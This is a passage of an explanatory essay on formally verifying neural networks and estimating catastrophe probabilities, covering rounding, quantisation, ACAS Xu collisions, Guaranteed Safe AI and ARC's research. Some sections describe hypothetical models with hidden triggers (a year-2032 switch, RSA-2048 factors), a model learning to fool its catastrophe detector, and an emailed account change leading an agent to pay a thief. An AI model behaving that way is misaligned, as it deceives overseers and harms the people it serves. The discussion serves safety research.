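where E is a bound on the effect of rounding anywhere in the region. For example, if L is 4 and ε is 0.3, a lead of 1.5 is enough in exact arithmetic, because 1.5 is more than 1.2. If rounding could take away another 0.4, the input no longer gets a certificate.

The table shows the share of test inputs certified. For the last column, Murray also ran the network at higher precision to measure part of the rounding error, instead of assuming the worst case.

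| Data | Exact arithmetic | With rounding | With rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The drop is small for most of the networks but large for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images contain more numbers, so the rounding bound is large compared with the small changes that the certificate has to cover. Network size isn't the reason, because a network with the same architecture dropped only about one percentage point on handwritten characters.

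All these results are for 32-bit numbers and simple networks without attention. Murray's method certified nothing with 16-bit floating point. That is discouraging for certifying language models, which commonly run in 16-bit formats. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is separate, unverified code.

A more direct approach is to verify the program's source code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

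Engineers can also make the deployed computation more predictable. Cooper and colleagues wrote GPU code that fixes the order of every sum in a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. In seven test cases, the outputs were identical to the last bit on three types of GPU. The code runs between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method for making different GPUs agree. It provides the fixed order that a practically sound verifier needs, though it doesn't prove any safety property itself. It also doesn't cover attention and several other steps, which could still vary.

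### Export and serving

Verifiers usually work on a copy of the network exported to another format. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the copy can differ from the original. Some export tools record the operations from a single run, so they miss any branch that the run didn't take. Two programs may also differ in how they treat padding or attention masks, which determine which tokens a head may look at. A verifier could then prove a true theorem about a network with the wrong mask.

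The TorchLean system avoids the separate copy by defining the network once in the proof checker Lean and using that definition both to run the network and to prove properties of it. Outside solvers can suggest bounds, but a result counts as proved only if Lean checks it. The proof does not cover fast GPU code. TorchLean records the explicit assumption that this code agrees with the formal definition, which engineers can test.

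This closes part of the gap, but with much slower computation and fewer proved results. One stage of training a small controller took about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary software. On 30 robustness questions about digit classifiers, the best Lean-checked method proved 6, while an outside solver reported 13.

The software that serves a model can also change the model's behaviour. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models intermittently got worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company traced this to three separate faults in its infrastructure, which spans three hardware platforms. A theorem about the models' weights would not have revealed any of these faults.

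Even the input may differ from the one in the theorem. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for one Llama model inserts the current date. The inputs therefore changed when tests ran past midnight, which at first looked like a hardware effect. A theorem about a fixed list of prompts would not cover the same prompts with a new date.

### Compression and further training

Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on number sequences written by another model that had been told to prefer pandas. At 16 bits, the trained model gave "panda" as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral sequences.

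They then compressed the same model to 4 bits with two common methods. One raised the figure to 64% and the other lowered it to 29%. The rounding errors were almost the same size in both cases, but they were arranged differently, and this caused the different results. Compressing to 8 bits had little effect, and a preference the model had learned from text openly about pandas stayed stable even at 4 bits. Masud and Shefa conclude that safety tests must use the exact weights developers will deploy.

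Compression also affects learned features. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, kept a sparse autoencoder fixed while rounding the weights of Gemma 2 2B, and counted a feature as surviving if its activations correlated above 0.9 with the original ones. The survival rate was 99.1% at 8 bits, 81.3% at 7, 51.3% at 6 and 12.4% at 4. At 7 bits, perplexity improved. Duan used the simplest form of rounding, so more careful methods may do less damage. Still, a proof that the original model refuses whenever a pathogen feature exceeds some threshold wouldn't automatically apply to the compressed model, and good general performance wouldn't show that it does.

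In Masud and Shefa's experiment, one compression method kept up to 98% of the strength of the internal direction linked to the preference, yet the model's answers changed. Developers therefore need to check both behaviour and features after compression.

Most next-token predictions survive quantisation. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) finds that in trained models, the errors added by each layer tend to cancel part of the error from earlier layers, and that the remaining error has little effect on the highest-ranked tokens. This explains why compressed models remain useful, but the tendency doesn't provide the bound that a worst-case guarantee needs. Safety behaviour may also be an exception. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) cites studies in which quantisation weakened refusals, shifted truthfulness, or brought back knowledge that developers had tried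 to remove.

Further training changes a model's weights and can change the mechanism that a proof relied on. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) compared circuits in a language model before and after fine-tuning, and found that methods that examine only the original model did not predict how its mechanisms would change.

### Redoing a proof after an update

A theorem about the old weights stays true, but it no longer describes the updated model. Verifiers normally start from scratch after any change, however small. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) avoid some of this work for branch-and-bound verifiers in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*. Their tool records how the verifier split the original problem into cases, removes the splits that didn't help, and starts the new proof from the rest. In a small worked example, this cuts the number of bounds to calculate from nine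 to three.

The tool recalculates the bounds with the new weights, so it produces a new proof without assuming that the old theorem still holds. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. This speedup helps with small networks that engineers can already verify, but it is far too small to make it feasible to verify a large language model.

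Another method saves regions of a middle layer's activity that the verifier has already proved safe. If a later question leads only to activity inside a saved region, the verifier can stop there. Researchers have used this method for related questions about one network and for compressed versions of it. But *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit varies widely with the network and how it was trained, and that reuse sometimes makes verification slower. The paper's tool, which decides when to reuse a region, was on average only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method.

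Anyone who relies on a theorem about a model also needs to know whether the model has changed since the proof. Somani published a hash of the verified model, a short code computed from its file that changes if any weight does. A hash identifies the weights, but not the software or hardware that runs them. *TAO* (2025) proposes a way to check the computation itself. The method accepts a result if each operation is within a set rounding tolerance, and traces any dispute to a single operation that others can recheck. The tolerances allow for ordinary differences between machines, but a change that stays within them would also pass.

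## From a correct output to a safe system

Even a theorem about the exact program that runs usually covers only a single call to the network, with one input and one output. A deployed system calls the network many times, and each output helps determine the next input. The best-studied example of this difference is ACAS Xu, the set of aircraft networks used in the field's oldest benchmark.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

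ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing. It tells the aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers computed a large table of the best advice for each situation. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each has six layers of 50 neurons and takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The advisories are a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict". The system picks a network and runs it once a second.

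Researchers have tested verifiers on these networks since 2017. *UR4NNV* (2024) describes ten standard properties, each of which requires that inputs from some region give outputs in a permitted region. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses one of them as a benchmark. A typical one, Property 3, requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. But whether a collision occurs also depends on how far the aircraft turns in the next second and on whether the next advisory reverses the turn, neither of which Property 3 covers.

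Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and aircraft together as a closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These conditions are easier than real ones, so the system should at least be safe under them. They counted it as a collision if the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

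### Working backwards from a collision

There are infinitely many ways for an encounter to start, so nobody can try them all. Bak and Tran instead started from the collisions and worked out what could have led to them, a method called backward reachability. To make the number of cases finite, they added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings before the network runs. The search then goes as follows:

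1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells, each with a narrow range of positions, speeds and headings and a particular last advisory. The first attempt had 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate every state the two aircraft could have been in one second earlier. The last advisory fixes the turn, so the equations of motion give these states exactly.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of the earlier states, and discard any state for which they give a different advisory from the one assumed.
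4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the remaining states, going back another second each time.
5. Stop if no states remain, which proves that the system can't reach that cell. Also stop if the aircraft in a remaining state are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active. In that case, an ordinary starting position leads to a collision.

For example, suppose two aircraft are 400 feet apart, closing head-on at 1,000 feet per second, and the last advisory was "clear of conflict". A second earlier they were 1,400 feet apart. If the network commands a turn at that distance, the last advisory could not have been "clear of conflict", so the search drops this history.

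A collision in the rounded system might not happen in the original one. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each path without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other, Bak and Tran made the rounding finer and searched again.

The search found collisions within a minute, and they also occurred with the original networks. In one case, the aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second (78 mph) when an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second (750 mph), starting 61,462 feet away. The published positions and speeds imply that the two would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. But after seven seconds the network advises a right turn, and the system keeps the aircraft turning right until it is in the intruder's path. After 61 seconds they are 254 feet apart. Property 3 never applies, because the intruder is never straight ahead.

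In another case, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and keeps the aircraft turning the same way, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear. A property that required an immediate turn would hold throughout. In a third case, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right late in the encounter, as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network's input jumps by 360 degrees, which Bak and Tran think probably caused the collision.

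They then looked for conditions under which the system is safe, and proved that no collision occurs if the aircraft's own speed stays between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The lower limit is about 680 mph, which is faster than airliners normally cruise. The theorem also applies only to the system with rounding added. Using the original networks, without rounding, they found a collision at 964 feet per second.

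Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses others. Each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude produced about 17 collisions. Across 100 batches, every collision involved an intruder faster than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

The networks were compressed from an early prototype, so these collisions are not evidence about any system in service. They do show that years of work on single-call properties had not settled whether the networks prevent collisions, which is the system's purpose.

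### When a property of one call is enough

A single-call property can guarantee safety over time if it is part of a larger argument. Suppose there is a set S of states such that

- every starting state is in S,
- no collision is in S, and
- from every state in S, the network's advisory leads to another state in S.

The system then starts in S and can never leave it, so it never reaches a collision. Only the third condition involves the network, and it concerns one call and the second of flight that follows. A set like S is called an invariant, and the hard part is finding one.

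*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) takes a similar approach to networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend. Earlier researchers had proved which advisories keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, so a verifier only has to check that the network always chooses one of those, without following the aircraft and network together through time. The paper reports input regions where networks fail this check. No comparable argument shows that satisfying Property 3 keeps an aircraft safe, since a network can satisfy it on every call and still steer the aircraft into a collision.

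### Agents whose outputs become their inputs

A language-model agent also works in a loop, because the results of its tool calls become part of its next input. Suppose a company lets an agent update suppliers' records. The agent can also pay any invoice under $5,000 that matches an order, as long as the money goes to the account in the supplier's record.

1. On Monday, an email that seems to come from a supplier gives a new bank account. The agent updates the record, as the rules permit.
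2. On Tuesday, a genuine invoice for $4,000 arrives. The agent finds the matching order.
3. The agent pays the invoice to the account in the record, as the rules permit.

Suppose a thief emails an AI agent that then makes three tool calls. The first call changes which account the third is allowed to pay, and the third sends the thief the money. A proof that every tool call obeys the rules would be correct, but it would not rule out this theft.

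A rule that covers the sequence could require a person to confirm any new account before the first payment to it. To enforce the rule, a program outside the model must record when the account changed and who confirmed it. Information-flow labels could also help if the supplier's record still carries the email's "untrusted" label on Tuesday.

Backward reachability would be much harder here. An encounter between two aircraft can be described by a few numbers, five possible advisories and known equations of motion. The state of an office includes every file and account the agent can change, and the people who read its emails. No equation gives all the situations that could lead to a theft. Even if the agent had only 20 possible tool calls, there would be about 10 trillion sequences of ten calls.

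### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proofs from an AI system's outputs to their consequences. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
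- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

In Bak and Tran's analysis, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the assumptions about the intruder, and the specification is that no collision occurs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a specification can only relate inputs to outputs. They rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, through models that experts have audited, to models proved to be sound abstractions of physics. A sound abstraction includes every event that can really happen, though it may also include some that can't.

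People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them, so that nobody has to predict what the person will do. For ACAS Xu, this could mean allowing the intruder to make any turn. But then there may be no controller that meets the specification, because a pilot who wants a collision and has the faster aircraft can chase the other one. To make the theorem true, somebody has to exclude some behaviours, and the guarantee is lost if a real pilot behaves in one of those ways.

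Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With n at 1,000, this is only about 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000, but 99.9% if ε is 1 in a million. The formula shows how accurate the model has to be, but someone still has to justify the value of ε.

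They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to prevent this. That doesn't follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of one plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try. Their last answer is more convincing. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

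### The British programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work, with mathematical guarantees, in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety.

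The programme has since cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann added in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme redirected the money to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application.

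In December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. A separate team will attack each system. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems, but the current funding is for software, which is much easier to model than patients or power grids. The programme hasn't yet shown that the original plan would have worked, but the change isn't evidence that it would have failed, because neither Dalrymple nor Ammann gave the difficulty of modelling the world as a reason for it.

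### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In August 2024, Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs would not give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a broken transistor in the lander's computer. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions.

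Living things are much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Social effects may be even harder to model. Whether a chatbot's answer spreads misinformation depends on who passes it on and who believes it, and developers don't know in advance whose minds they would need to model.

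Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the initial state of the world. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that perfect physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They propose to estimate such facts from data and allow for the uncertainty. Dickson replies that collecting the data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling.

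Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, agreed with many of the details but not with the conclusion. Omohundro's main reply was that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, and don't have to verify existing ones. They can write a program and its proof together even though no method can verify every possible program.

Omohundro also argued that testing can't protect against capable attackers, who look for the rare inputs that make a system fail. AI will make such attackers far more common, so he expects that critical software and hardware will need proofs. AI should also make the proofs easier to write.

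The argument about testing is sound, because an intruder pilot who wanted a collision could choose the speeds and positions that random simulation almost never reached. But it shows only that a proof would be valuable, not that one is possible. The prediction that proofs would become easier to produce has also held up, as AI systems now write difficult machine-checked ones. However, Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs and doubted that it would help as much with models, data and specifications. Ammann likewise expects that as proofs become easier, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

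Designing for verification works best when the property to be proved concerns the designed system itself. Bak and Tran's rounding step is a small example. It makes the networks behave like a large table, so a computer can check every entry whatever the network's size or type. If engineers ran the rounded version, the proof would apply to the system in use. Ammann cites a larger example, an earlier US military programme that built verified components. These withstood sustained expert attacks, including on a crewed helicopter.

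A proof can show that a program never reveals its encryption keys, but it is much harder to prove that a system can't harm anything else. In the same online discussion, a commenter asked how anyone could prove that a program's ordinary messages won't trigger an unknown fault in someone else's database. That would require a model of every system the messages might reach. Omohundro's stated aim is narrower. He wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI and to control the hardware that AI runs on. Dickson's objections are much weaker against this aim than against a guarantee that an AI system will never harm people.

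For some physical dangers, proving something narrower also avoids the hardest modelling. Another commenter pointed out that advocates had proposed DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Proving that doesn't require simulating a body. The machine's software would check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, and a proof could show that it rejects every match. The software wouldn't stop a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, and somebody would still have to make sure that the machine runs the verified version.

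### What failed in verified software

Verified software shows how well proofs hold up when people design a system to be verified. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that have to keep their copies of data consistent. Their developers had proved that the main program follows its specification, but the code that connects it to the network and the disk is unverified.

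| Part of the system | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting code | 11 | A server expected to receive each request in one piece, and crashed when part of one arrived. |
| Specification | 2 | A version that could carry out the same request twice still passed verification. |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve any program if the prover crashed. |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

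Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in the verified systems for more than eight months. They searched specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules that keep the computers consistent, and found none. In four widely used unverified systems, a year of bug reports included 12 protocol bugs. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that the proofs worked well for what they covered.

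The specification bug in IronFleet shows how a gap can go unnoticed. The program ignored repeated requests, but the specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn this protection off, and the program still passed verification. For a bank, that could mean making the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this behaviour, but a user who assumed it did would still have been at risk.

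The verification tool had a more basic fault. It stopped reading the verifier's output after a message that reported no errors, so it missed the next message, which reported that the prover had crashed. It then approved the program, even if it contained a plainly false statement. The copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible files.

One of the 11 bugs in the connecting-code group was in a function generated from verified code. When one of Verdi's computers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server. The proof did not rule out this crash because it assumed unlimited memory.

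Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts met, so developers knew where to concentrate their tests. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

AI agents have similar connecting code, which turns the model's text into tool calls. Verdi's connecting code used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for line breaks inside a user's data, so a user could hide extra commands in a single request. The same mistake in an agent could let a permitted tool call contain a forbidden one, even if every model output had the proved property.

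## Estimating the chance of catastrophe instead of proving its absence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the proofs about finding the largest number in a list, doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. It is looking for a way to use a network's internal structure to estimate how likely the network is to cause a catastrophe, though such an estimate, unlike a theorem, can be wrong.

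### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center explained the reasons in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). As with the largest-number models, a proof has to assume the worst about every possible interaction between parts of a network, and each resulting error term loosens the bound. Ruling out these interactions would require proving that some structure is absent, which is often very hard. For example, mathematicians in 2024 had no proof that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although they had no reason to doubt it.

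In a heuristic explanation, we instead assume that there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. For example, if the digits of π behave like random digits, a tenth should be zeros. This is a best guess, which we would revise if somebody found a pattern.

ARC gives a small example of such a revision. A circuit computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), and each input is independently true half the time, so each bracket is true a quarter of the time. Treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate that the circuit returns "true" 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. But both brackets contain x₂, and accounting for this raises the estimate to 1/8. This is correct, because the circuit returns "true" only when all three inputs are true. Someone who knew only how often each bracket is true could guarantee only that the answer lies between 0 and 1/4.

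Hilton measures the quality of an explanation by how much surprise it leaves, in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. In Hilton's example, a circuit with eight inputs returns "true" for all 256 input combinations.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106 | 107 |
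| The last gate is an OR, and one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The best explanation has the lowest total. In this example it is also a proof, since "A or not A" is always true, but ARC doesn't require explanations to be proofs. For the transformers that find the largest number, ARC wrote a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

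### A model, a distribution and a detector

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how developers could use such estimates for safety. The method needs a model M, an input distribution D and a catastrophe detector C, which returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The aim is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D.

The detector could be a group of language models that investigates each output at length. Running it on every output in deployment might take too much computation, so developers couldn't just use it as a filter. Instead, they would train the model to lower the estimated probability, while a second process searched for distributions that raise it.

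The obvious way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to run the model many times and count how often one occurs, but with too few runs this can't distinguish one small probability from another. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, considers developers who can run a model 10,000 times. If the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million per run, there is a 99% chance that they won't see one. They would probably also see none if the probability were one in 100,000 or one in a trillion.

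Knowing the model's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. If each condition holds one time in a million, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million runs, whereas seeing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

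### A model that waits for 2032

Even an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ can matter, because an event that is extremely rare under one distribution can be common under another, as the transfer bounds allow. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. It behaves well until the evidence suggests that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different.

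Developers could try to trigger this behaviour by changing the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect that other details don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising details that nobody can predict, such as the name of the president. Most of the resulting articles would be unconvincing, but a few might contain the right combination. An estimator could analyse the network and might find three neurons that each respond to one detail, then calculate that the harmful behaviour occurs if all three are active. It could then give this behaviour a probability above zero even if nobody has found an article that triggers it.

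Sometimes finding such an input is practically impossible. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that returns the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit code. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular code, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

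### Experiments on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model giving its highest score to a particular token. They drew inputs from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each token is independent of the others. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities using about 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

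Two of the methods draw inputs from a distribution that makes the target token more likely, then correct for this by giving less weight to each input that produces it. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original counts for a thousandth as much.

Another method uses the model's internal activity just before its final scores. It splits the activity for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, as though the two were independent. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, which a program can check quickly by sorting. The estimate is the share of combinations for which the target token wins.

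Both search methods did better than recombination, and all three did better than ordinary sampling, which almost never produces the target token within the budget. Wu and Hilton still want to develop methods that use the model's internals, because a search has to find the bad inputs and may fail when they are well hidden. Training a model against the results of a search is also much the same as ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find bad inputs and train on them.

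A newer comparison on the same models is less favourable to searching. Wu and Hilton (2024) adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use. They did this partly because their measure of error is undefined when an estimate is zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used a measure that works without this adjustment. They found that the searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombination tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens.

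Parulekar and Liu also built a method that estimates the rare event's probability in stages. If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten, the whole event has a probability of one in a billion. At each stage, the method keeps the examples of internal activity that come closest to producing the token and generates new ones near them. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination did better because it usually overestimated.

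For a safety decision, an underestimate is usually more dangerous than an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their method's worst underestimates to its formula for the distribution of internal activity, which fits rare combinations poorly. A very low estimate could therefore come from this poor fit rather than from a safe model.

These experiments are also far simpler than the problem ARC wants to solve. Wu and Hilton point out that developers could simply block a single dangerous token. The real worry is long responses and plans that involve the outside world.

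### The matching sampling principle

After these experiments, ARC turned to simpler networks and a more theoretical question. If someone runs a network on n random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is the variance of the network's output divided by n. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for any type of network there is a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well:

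average squared error ≤ variance / n,

using about as much computation as n runs. The estimator also receives an explanation of the network's structure, which can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights. The error is an average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, since otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer to a single question.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose an analysis of a network's weights predicts an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its prediction only for those 100 inputs until it was given an explanation of why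 the network returns 1. By the same rule, good behaviour in tests would be almost no evidence of good behaviour elsewhere unless something in the network explained it, so the tests that the 2032 model passes would do little by themselves to lower the estimated chance of catastrophe.

People wouldn't need to understand the explanation, which could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. ARC plans to build it during training, because results in cryptography suggest that structure in the finished weights could be impossible to find. If building the explanation took as much computation as training the network, the total computation would double.

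Most of the progress so far concerns networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) main method, cumulant propagation, starts with the averages, variances and correlations of the inputs and estimates the same quantities for each layer in turn. It resembles interval arithmetic, but tracks typical behaviour instead of the most extreme possible values. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) showed that this takes less arithmetic than sampling for wide networks of ordinary layers. The saving in running time is less clear, because a small share of the operations takes up most of the time. In 2026, ARC also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

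Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that the estimator must account for. By late 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but hadn't fully solved even this case. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, wrote in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that "we can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks". He said explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, would be a huge milestone.

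### Errors that the estimate inherits

Even a perfect estimator would give only the probability that a particular detector flags an output on a particular distribution. Hilton acknowledges that this leaves open how to define a catastrophe.

As with a judge model, the estimate leaves out any catastrophe the detector misses. If catastrophes occur on one input in a million and the detector misses 1% of them, developers could train the probability of a flagged output down to one in a trillion and still have a catastrophe on one input in 100 million, which is 10,000 times the estimated rate. ARC expects that a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it.

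Errors in the input distribution can be even larger. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, a prompt has all three about 8 times in a trillion. But if the same prompts tend to have all three, the probability could be as high as 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on what people write, so analyzing the model's weights can't determine it.

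According to Matolcsi, ARC answered that an estimator only has to reflect the correlations the model has learned. Matolcsi considers this reasonable but doubts that it would give useful estimates of accidental misbehaviour, since a model has no particular reason to have learned how often people will trigger its faults. *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests another answer, in which developers learn about real inputs from samples and keep the mechanistic analysis for the model. Samples of the model's behaviour may be misleading because training has optimised it to look good, but nobody has optimised the world in this way, apart from possible tampering with the data. However, ARC has spent very little time on concrete versions of this idea.

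The distribution doesn't have to match real use if developers only want a number to train against. Matolcsi finds this use more promising, but notes that somebody still has to construct realistic distributions that contain the trigger. In an old example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A distribution of random guesses would contain the right factors so rarely that training would not noticeably change the model's response to them. ARC hopes to define such inputs indirectly, for example as "texts that contain the factors of RSA-2048", without producing one. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out way to do this.

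Matolcsi also doubts that anyone could estimate the probabilities that matter. One example is the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". Countless different stories could lead to that ending, and if ChatGPT can search the web, the probability also depends on what is on the internet.

### Looking for the wrong reasons

ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection as an answer to a fooled detector. It would also handle inputs unlike those in the distribution, because it would check each new input in deployment. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) illustrates the idea with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The people in charge can see the diamond only through cameras.

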